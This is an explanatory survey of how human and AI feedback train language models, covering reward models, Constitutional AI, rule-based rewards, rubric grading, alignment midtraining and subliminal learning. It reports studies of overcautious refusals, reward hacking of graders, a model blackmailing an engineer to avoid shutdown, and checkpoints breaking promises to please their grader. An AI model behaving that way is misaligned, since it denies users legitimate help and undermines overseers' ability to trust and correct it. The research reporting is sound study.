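If every contractor picks the more popular response with the same probability p, independently of the others, two contractors agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 72.6% then gives a p of about 84%, so about one label in six would go against the majority. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, so those labels can't be identified from its records. In the 2020 summary project, taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, close to the 78% expected under this simple model.

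### The reward-model loss

The rankings trained a reward model, which gives a response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Each contractor ranked K responses at once, with K between 4 and 9, and software split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. For one prompt, the loss is

loss = −[2 / K(K − 1)] × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the preferred response in a pair, y_l is the other, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and the loss for that pair is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31.

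A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, but they all come from one person on one occasion. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset as separate examples, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

The reward model also predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it was not trained on. The researchers split the contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for contractors in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the group left out, so most of what the model learned was common to the contractors. The test provides little evidence about people outside that team of 40.

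During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also penalized the language model for moving too far from its starting point. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the InstructGPT model often hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect they caused this by telling contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. They could trace the hedging to the instructions because they had written them, whereas from the rankings alone they could have learned only that hedged answers tended to win.

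### Constitutional AI

An earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trace this to the instructions for crowdworkers, who were asked to choose the more harmless response. A refusal is always harmless. Correcting the problem with human feedback would have meant collecting new labels. The team instead wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model apply them.

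The first stage produces demonstrations:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a request designed to draw out harmful content. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. A prompt tells the model to criticize its answer under one principle, for instance by listing anything unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbor's privacy.
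3. Another prompt tells it to rewrite the answer accordingly. The new answer advises against hacking.
4. Software repeats steps 2 and 3 until there are four revisions, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time.
5. A pretrained model is fine-tuned on all the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

Anthropic had a model criticize and revise answers to 182,831 requests. People had written 42,496 of the requests, and a model had written the rest. This produced about 731,000 revised answers, each with a written criticism. Bai and colleagues found that the criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, though the revisions still removed most of the harmful content. With large models, skipping the criticism made no noticeable difference. An engineer therefore can't assume that a stored criticism explains the revision, even though the data appears to meet level 4 of the transparency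 scale, where every label comes with a reason.

The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each request. A separate feedback model sees the conversation, one principle from a second set of 16, and the responses as options A and B. One principle asks which response a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The software reads the probability the feedback model gives to each letter and scales the two to add up to 1. If A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.10, the label is [0.75, 0.25]. Training the reward model on this soft label with cross-entropy gives

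loss = −0.75 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.25 log σ(r_B − r_A)

which is lowest when A scores log 3, or about 1.1 points, above B. A hard label of [1, 0] would keep pushing the scores apart. Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked much better than hard ones.

They also let the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. The reasoning usually settled on one answer, so the probabilities came out near 0% or 100%, and the assistant trained on them gave more extreme responses. The team got better results by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Those labels therefore partly reflect the team's limit rather than the probabilities the model produced.

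The reward model was trained on 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labeled by the feedback model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by people, so people still labeled 43% of the comparisons. People had also written the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and many of the requests, and the process started from a helpful model trained on human preference labels.

At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers rated the assistant trained with Constitutional AI as less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparison gave Constitutional AI an advantage, because the human labels dated from when Anthropic rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers judging the results had new instructions to prefer engagement over evasion. Better instructions for the human labelers might have closed some of the gap. The experiment is stronger evidence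 that a model can apply a changed policy without a new round of human labeling than that model-generated labels are better than human ones.

That speed also helped with the new assistant's faults. After too much training, it scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers. They did not measure the effect, but the responses seemed to improve.

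### Google's comparison of human and AI feedback

Constitutional AI changed the instructions and the labeler at once. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the labelers more directly. At Google, they trained one reward model on existing human preference labels and another on a large language model's labels for the same kind of data. They then used each to train a much smaller language model. To reduce position bias, the labeling model saw each pair in both orders, and the team averaged the results. People judged the outcome:

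| | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people liked summaries and helpful replies from models trained on AI labels about as much as those from models trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two kinds of labels worked no better than using human labels alone, though the team tried only some ways of combining them.

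With its best prompt, the labeling model agreed with human preferences on 78% of summary pairs. The researchers call this good in absolute terms, since human labelers in that dataset agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. But they had kept only pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident, which are easier to judge. They applied no such filter to helpful and harmless replies, where the best agreement was 69% and 72%, respectively.

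A labeling model's agreement with people was also a poor guide to the quality of the model trained on its labels. A small labeling model matched human preferences on only 63% of summary pairs, yet people preferred summaries from the model trained on its labels to the starting model's 68% of the time. The figure for the large labeling model was 71%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If many of the small model's mistakes were random, they would have largely canceled out in training, as random labels did in the digit experiments by Rolnick and colleagues. In another test by the Google team, however, labels that agreed more closely with people did produce a better model.

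The team also tried training without a preference dataset. In this version, the labeling model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward is its average rating, weighted by probability:

s = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

When a model was trained directly on AI-generated scores of its responses, people preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from the version that used a small labeler and a separate reward model. The direct scores stay relevant as the model changes because they rate its current responses, whereas a reward model has learned from older ones. But an auditor has no finished dataset to inspect unless engineers save the scores.

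### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

A principle such as "choose the less harmful response" leaves much to the model's discretion. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a company with a detailed safety policy needs tighter control. Gaps in instructions had already caused problems with their human labels. In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators favored replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is no use to people in other countries.

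The team broke its policy into yes-or-no statements, or propositions, such as "the response contains a short apology" and "the response criticizes the user". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φᵢ that each one is true of a response c to a prompt p. The total reward is

R(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

where R_rm comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and each weight wᵢ says how much a proposition counts. Suppose that a refusal is the right response, R_rm is 1, and the weights are 2 for refusing and −1.5 for criticizing the user. A refusal that scores 0.98 and 0.90 on these gets 1 + 1.96 − 1.35 = 1.61. A polite refusal that scores 0.98 and 0.05 gets 2.89.

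Software learned the weights from model-written responses whose correct ranking followed from the policy. For each pair, the loss was

max(0, 1 + R(worse response) − R(better response))

so the weights changed until the better response led by at least one point. There were only about 20 features for each type of response, and fitting the weights took minutes on a laptop. Researchers labeled 518 responses by hand to improve the grader's prompts. On these, the largest grader was right about 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

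Researchers who could not see which model had written each response compared three versions:

| Training | Safe responses | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages with equal weight. A company that considers an unsafe answer far worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer the version with human labels. That version also gave safe responses more often to unsafe requests from a public collection of chats, 99.8% compared with 96.0%.

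The first model trained on human safety labels had done much worse, refusing every safe request in the test set. The researchers found that annotators had included a bad refusal in only a third of their examples for safe requests, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. These labels caused the excessive refusals even though they made up just 1% of the reward model's data. The team replaced one poor response in each set for a safe request with a refusal from a list of about 50, then trained again. The figures in the table are for the corrected version.

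An audit that checked labels one at a time would probably have missed this fault, because each ranking could be right even though the data lacked comparisons in which a refusal lost. Mu and colleagues point out that rule-based rewards penalize an unnecessary refusal whenever one appears in training, so they do not rely on annotators having included enough examples. The method still depends on the grader, however. The automatic tests used the same propositions as the training, so a mistake in the grader could have affected both, which makes the human evaluation more important.

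The method suits qualities that people can break into simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology." Mu and colleagues expected the quality of an essay to be harder to judge this way. Lambert describes how developers later used rubrics to extend AI feedback to such tasks.

### Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3

By 2024, NVIDIA and Meta were fine-tuning large models mostly on model-generated data. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) states that over 98% of the model's alignment data was synthetic. Only about 20,000 items had human annotations, half of them demonstrations and half preference data. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using human annotators more heavily, though models still generated most of the fine-tuning data.

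| | Nemotron-4 340B | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Mostly model-written, plus some from real chatbot users | From annotators talking to models, plus model-written tasks |
| Responses | Written by earlier models in the project | Written by recent versions of Llama 3; annotators improved some |
| Preference labels | Mostly from a reward model; answer keys or programs where possible | From annotators, in six rounds |
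| Choice of demonstrations | Reward model removed low-scoring dialogues | Reward model often picked the best of 10 to 30 responses |

At first, NVIDIA used a language model to choose between responses. It asked the model to judge each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept only consistent verdicts. On a benchmark of pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart, this kind of judge was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. NVIDIA's reward model scored 87%, so the company switched to it for later versions of the dataset.

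That reward model was trained on *HelpSteer2* (2024), the set of 10,000 human-annotated items, in which people rated responses for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. It then helped choose the better response in a preference dataset of 300,000 examples. If the annotators shared a mistaken idea of helpfulness, the reward model could repeat it across this much larger dataset. NVIDIA published the human annotations, the reward model and the prompts that generated the data, so outsiders can look for such a mistake.

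*HelpSteer2* also reports that models trained with 10,000 preference pairs and 100,000 demonstrations matched Llama 3 70B Instruct, which used about 10 million samples. Nemotron-4 340B wrote most of those demonstrations, and the count leaves out the data used to train that model, so the result doesn't show that human labels are almost unnecessary.

Meta's annotators compared responses from two models and marked how strongly they preferred one, on a four-point scale. They could then edit the preferred response, and the edited version ranked above the original, which ranked above the rejected response. Meta trained only on pairs where the annotator considered one response "better" or "significantly better" and dropped those with a weaker preference. This makes the training signal clearer but removes the close calls, where other annotators would probably have disagreed most often.

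Meta found that models could not simply replace people, even for programming. Training the largest Llama 3 model on its own code did not help and sometimes made it worse. The team then had the model write tests for each program, ran them, and gave the model the errors. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after revision. Test results are more independent evidence than another model's opinion, but they were not fully independent here because the model wrote the tests and could change them when a program failed.

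Filtering generated data also caused problems. When earlier versions of Llama 3 scored code samples and Meta kept only those with perfect marks, benchmark results fell, mainly because the filter had removed the hardest problems. Meta then revised some of the difficult answers until they passed. To judge general quality, it used both a reward model and a Llama model. Their ratings often differed, and Meta kept any sample that either one rated highly.

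### Readable principles and missing disagreement

Bai and colleagues argue that a model's training is easier to understand from a short list of principles than from tens of thousands of private human labels, because nobody can read all the labels and summarize their effect. The argument is convincing, at least about the developer's intentions, because anyone can read the 16 principles and object to one. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses without giving reasons, and outsiders could not have asked for them.

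Readers can learn less from the principles about how the model applied them, because two models can interpret "ethical" and "polite" differently, as with any prompt. Narrow propositions like those of Mu and colleagues reduce this problem.

Using one model also removes the differences between human raters. When 40 contractors label the data, their individual leanings partly cancel out in the reward model, but a single feedback model brings the same leaning to every label. The reward model then learns any bias common to model annotators, such as a preference for long answers. Bai and colleagues varied the principle from label to label, which made the reward model more robust, but the same feedback model interpreted every principle.

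A soft label can hide this loss. A label of [0.3, 0.7] in the Wikipedia data meant that ten people had split three to seven, whereas in Constitutional AI it means that one model put a 70% probability on one option. Even a well-calibrated probability does not identify the people who would have chosen the other response or what they objected to.

Human feedback had already lost much of the information about disagreement between raters. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagreed, and that the average preference may be the wrong target when a response mainly affects a minority group. OpenAI could have paid more contractors to label the same pairs, whereas running one feedback model again would mostly repeat its first answer.

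### Correcting AI feedback with human labels

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, adapt prediction-powered inference to preference training, so that a small set of human labels corrects the bias in many AI labels. Their first method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For one pair, the DPO loss is

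ℓ = −log σ(β log[π(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives the same response, and β controls how close the model in training stays to the starting model. The formula is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the score.

The corrected loss uses N pairs with AI labels and n pairs with both kinds:

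L = (1/N) Σ ℓ(AI label) − (1/n) Σ wᵢ [ℓ(AI labelᵢ) − ℓ(human labelᵢ)]

The weight wᵢ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the responses in the two sets, and equals 1 if the same model wrote both. Suppose a candidate model has an average loss of 0.50 on the AI labels. On the human-labeled sample, its loss is 0.48 using the AI labels but 0.62 using the human ones. The corrected loss is 0.50 − (0.48 − 0.62) = 0.64, which removes the candidate's advantage from responses that only the AI prefers.

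Xia and colleagues prove that the gap in reward between the resulting model and the best possible one is at most of the order of

(1/βε) × [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × ‖ŵ − w‖]

where v measures the complexity of the models considered, ε is a lower limit on certain probabilities, and ŵ is the estimate of w. The important quantity is ν, the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. In the second term, halving ν has the same effect as doubling the number of human labels. But ν can't get close to zero if people disagree among themselves. With raters like InstructGPT's, under the simple model above, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would differ from about one human label in six.

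The team proposes a second method that does not assume a single scale of scores can explain all preferences. Its error from imperfect estimates depends on the AI's error multiplied by the error in estimating how the human-labeled responses were produced, so the method does well if either is small.

In the first method's test on film reviews, models learned to write positive text. The table shows how often a separate sentiment classifier rated each model's text as more positive than the starting model's.

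| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | 83.9% |
| Corrected DPO | 93.3% |
| Ordinary DPO with every label correct | 96.1% |

The "AI" labels in this test were the reference labels with 40% flipped at random, and the "human" labels came from GPT-4o mini. Random flips are easier to overcome than the consistent errors of a real AI judge, such as a preference for long answers. The formula should correct consistent errors too, but this experiment did not test that. The team also did not train a model on the correct 20% of labels alone, so it is unclear how much the other 80% contributed.

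As with prediction-powered inference, the correction fails if the supposedly human labels come from a chatbot. It also moves the model toward the preferences of whoever supplied the sample. If a company used InstructGPT's 40 contractors, the correction would make the AI's preferences match theirs, including any preference for hedged answers that their instructions had encouraged.

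## Rubrics, model graders and paid experts, 2025 and 2026

Mu and colleagues had expected essay quality to be hard to break into yes-or-no statements. By 2025, researchers were trying to break the quality of medical advice and answers to open-ended science questions into similar statements. In the basic setup, an expert writes a task and a rubric, which lists what a good response should contain and how much each item counts. A language model, the grader, uses the rubric to score many responses, and the scores are used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

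Programs can check many answers in math and coding directly, so rubrics matter most where no such check exists. Rubrics can also supplement these checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning steps even when the final answer is correct.

### Scoring one medical answer

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Scale AI, the labeling firm that had supplied contractors to OpenAI. One question in the experiments is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky.

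The rubric for this question gives positive weights to good features and a negative weight to one fault. A later Scale AI study, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gives a reward formula that handles both:

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the grader decides that the criterion holds and 0 if not. The first sum covers the good features, and the second covers the faults. Suppose one answer works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq without a warning, while another recommends about 150 mEq in a single sentence and explains the danger of going faster.

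| Criterion | Weight | Full dose, with working | Safe dose, no working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | No | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | No |
| Explains what the acid measurement means | 2 | No | No |
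| Gives the full dose without a warning | −1 | Yes | No |
| **Reward** | | 8/23 = 0.35 | 10/23 = 0.43 |

The fourth criterion has two parts, and the first answer, the dangerous one, meets only one of them. If the grader credits the criterion anyway, that answer's reward rises to 11/23, or 0.48, which is higher than the safe answer's. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each question and used a training method that makes a response more likely if it scores above its group's average. If the group contained only these two answers, that one grading decision would make training favor the dangerous answer instead of the safe one.

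Models wrote most of the study's rubrics, working from reference answers. To compare sources of rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| How the grader scored training responses | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
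| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models could therefore write rubrics about as well as people could, provided they had a good answer to work from. In the main experiments, rubrics raised HealthBench scores by up to 31% in relative terms over ratings without a rubric, and scores on a multiple-choice science test by 7%. GPT-4o mini supplied the training rewards and also judged the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain may come from answers that suited this grader. That is less likely to explain the gain on the science test, because multiple-choice questions have fixed answers.

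### When scores rise and answers get worse

Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task better. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of one small model with different graders. They compared the graders with a panel of three stronger models that were not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

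Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, but the medical model trained with that grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

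Of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, 36% had several parts, and the response met only some of them, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact one. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. A second grader may therefore miss many of the errors the first one makes.

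The rubrics caused another problem, which a better grader did not solve. When the panel of three models graded medical answers with the rubric, it rated the model trained with the strong grader higher on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel rated the untrained model higher on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and only 9% rewarded it for making true claims or avoiding a fault, so the model could raise its score by writing more.

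This explanation is plausible but rests on correlations, since the team did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing all the criteria about faults left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that models write weak criteria about faults because predicting which mistakes will occur takes experience, in which case experts should write those criteria.

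The panel could also be wrong, though its members agreed with medical and science experts about as much as such experts agree with one another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by adding known biases to a grader and studying how training exploits them.

Consulting three large models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a test that uses only the trained model. They gave it the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable it found those answers without the rubric. As this gap shrinks, the model writes more as it would with the rubric, even when the rubric is absent. With the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked, so an engineer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training.

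### What a record of the scores can hold

Scale AI's medical dataset has about 20,000 questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. Grading 16 responses to every question produces about 2.4 million verdicts in one pass through the data. People cannot review them all, but software can store each one with the rubric, the rubric's author, the response, the grading prompt and the exact versions of both models. Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt also asks the grader to explain each verdict, and the team used those explanations to sort the mistakes.

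Such a record comes close to level 4 of the transparency scale, since the criteria are readable even if the grader's explanations are unreliable. Some methods record much less. In the version that did best overall for Gunjal and colleagues, the grader read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, so a reader of the record cannot tell which criterion the grader misjudged.

An engineer who discovers that a criterion is wrong can use a complete record to find every response it affected, then rewrite the criterion and run the grader again. The same repair works for a labeling function, but here it is only partial, because the saved responses came from a model that earlier scores had already changed. Regrading corrects the scores of those responses but can't produce the ones the model would have written if the scores had been right from the start. To get those, the engineer has to return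 to a checkpoint from before the error and repeat the training.

### Documents generated from one specification

Some alignment data has no score or verdict for each item. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, define alignment midtraining as further training of a pretrained model, generally before fine-tuning, on ordinary-looking documents about facts, rules or motives that should shape its later behavior. The model learns to predict each next word, as in pretraining:

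L = −Σₜ log P(wordₜ | all earlier words)

Every word is a label in the technical sense, but no one has judged whether any particular word is right.

Anthropic generates documents like these from the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The first Constitutional AI experiments used a list of short principles, whereas the new constitution mostly explains the reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. In its announcement, Anthropic says Claude uses the text to write training material for future versions: documents that teach the constitution, relevant conversations, responses that fit its values, and rankings of possible responses. One specification can therefore shape demonstrations, preference labels and documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also mentions developing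 Claude's character "via training on documents like this one".

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic makes the documents:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
2. It divides each into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. This gives several thousand.
3. For each subtype, Claude reads the constitution and writes several documents.
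4. A new instance of Claude compares each document with the constitution and rewrites it.
5. A filter removes any that still conflict with the constitution.

The collection grew to more than 300 million tokens, including some fiction. If the team's version of the constitution was about as long as the published one, the collection had more than 8,000 tokens of training text for each token of the constitution.

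The team tested the method on a fictional scenario where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on constitutional documents and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think earlier Claude models fell back on what they had learned about AI from science fiction, because most of their safety training consisted of chats in which the model could not act on its own.

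An auditor would struggle to judge one of these documents by itself. The prompts have Claude leave out dates and authors' names, since invented ones might contradict real facts. Only a separate record can therefore show when and how a document was made. They also call for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, so a document is an error if it shows Claude violating the constitution, but not necessarily if it disagrees with it.

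Even with ordinary demonstrations, an engineer who has only the training examples may not see the instructions that made them effective. For one dataset, the team had Claude write responses with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, then deleted the instructions before training. Training on demonstrations written without extra instructions lowered the average rate of misconduct on three tests from 22% to 15%. With the best set of instructions, the rate fell to about 3%.

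*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that changing the model that writes the documents also had substantial effects on the trained model. Training a small model on the paper's roughly 3,000 documents raised its score on a test of compassion toward animals to 77%, compared with 40% for training on questions and answers. The comparison favors the documents because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the test, so patterns shared by the documents and the grader may have raised the score further. The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

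Baines and colleagues also found the effects fragile. They invented a trading world in which a dispatcher can follow a charter or choose the cheapest crew. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that put profit first, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still explained and endorsed the charter about as well as before.

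Documents alone were also a weak way to teach a rule. Two clauses appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with these clauses from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that their improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. But that training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues tested the effect of later data that conflicts with the documents, though their methods may differ from those used inside AI companies. Their result is a good reason to keep auditing small sets of labeled examples, since 164 examples can outweigh a huge collection of documents, and interviewing the model might not reveal it.

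### Models that learn to please their grader

Generated documents can also help measure what a model has learned from its grader. If a grader rewards honest answers, a model may learn to be honest or learn to do whatever scores well, and its behavior and training records will look the same either way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing models' beliefs about the grader.

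The team took checkpoints from early and late in one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on generated documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the task only by using that tool.

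| Checkpoint | Broke promise, told grader rewards completion | Broke promise, told grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

For most of its tests, the team measured such differences in log-odds:

gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ is the rate of a behavior when the grader favors it and the other authority opposes it, and p₂ is the rate when the grader opposes it and the other authority favors it. This scale keeps differences near 0% or 100% from looking too small. The rates in the table give a gap of 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

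The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise, but telling it that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty had little effect. A second test, in which models could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The researchers also tested which side the model took when the grader's preference conflicted with that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law over trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their choices between the other authorities changed much less. This makes it unlikely that later checkpoints simply followed the documents more closely. In another experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift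 toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence for a trend over training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. Højmark and colleagues did not test whether rubric grading has the same effect. If it does, correcting every score would not be enough, because even perfectly accurate scores can teach a model to try to satisfy the grader. The team warns that alignment training might then teach a model what graders reward without changing its values.

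### The people who still do the work

These methods could be read as showing that models have replaced human labelers. In Scale AI's experiments, models wrote most of the rubrics and applied all of them in training, and human-written rubrics gave no better results. Claude generates and edits Anthropic's documents.

Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day per contractor. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Scale AI's Outlier and similar platforms as middlemen that recruit programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists for companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Pay can reach $150 an hour or more, but Mercor's average implies that most of its contractors earn a much lower rate or work short days.

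At the average price that Snow and colleagues paid for crowdworker labels in 2008, $150 would have bought about 126,000 labels, without adjusting for inflation. But a model grader can now apply an expert's work many times. If a specialist paid $150 an hour spends two hours on a rubric with seven criteria, and the grader applies it to 16 responses in each of five passes, the $300 yields 560 verdicts at about 54 cents each, plus the cost of running the grader. A rubric or constitution that covers many tasks spreads the cost over far more judgments, but it also carries the expert's mistakes into them.

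Human judgment has not moved entirely to well-paid specialists, however. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America with the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The union had an interest in documenting poor conditions, and 160 workers may not represent the whole industry. The workers' answers also bear on label quality. Some 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training, and more than half of those given a time estimate for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately.

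Models now make most of the individual judgments in rubric training, but people still influence what counts as a good answer. A comparison by Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI supports this, since model-written rubrics lost 3.9 points without a reference answer. However, Scale AI sells human expertise, so that conclusion suits its business, and some reference answers in its wider datasets came from stronger models rather than people.

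Rubrics should make the human contribution easier to trace, because each is a short text with an author, but that author may work for a contractor several steps removed from the AI company. The Communications Workers of America report describes an opaque supply chain and restrictive nondisclosure agreements that discourage workers from speaking out. An outside auditor who wanted to know why a criterion has a weight of 5 might not be able to find the person who chose that weight, and that person might not be free to answer.

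## Errors passed on through model-generated data, and how they are traced

Experiments since 2025 have shown that a model can acquire a trait from training data that has nothing to do with that trait, an effect called subliminal learning. These results undermine the usual assumption behind checks on model-generated data, which is that a harmful example will look harmful to a careful reader.

### Subliminal learning

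Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, gave a teacher model a trait and then had it produce unrelated data. Their simplest experiment had five steps:

1. A system prompt, meaning standing instructions placed before the conversation, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls.
2. This teacher continued lists of random numbers.
3. Software discarded any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers.
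4. The team fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the owl prompt.
5. They asked the student to name its favorite animal.

The student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no owl prompt, barely changed. Preferences also passed through computer code. In another test, the teacher was a model fine-tuned to behave badly, and the filter also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Its student gave harmful answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for the control. Bad behavior also passed from teacher to student through written reasoning about math problems.

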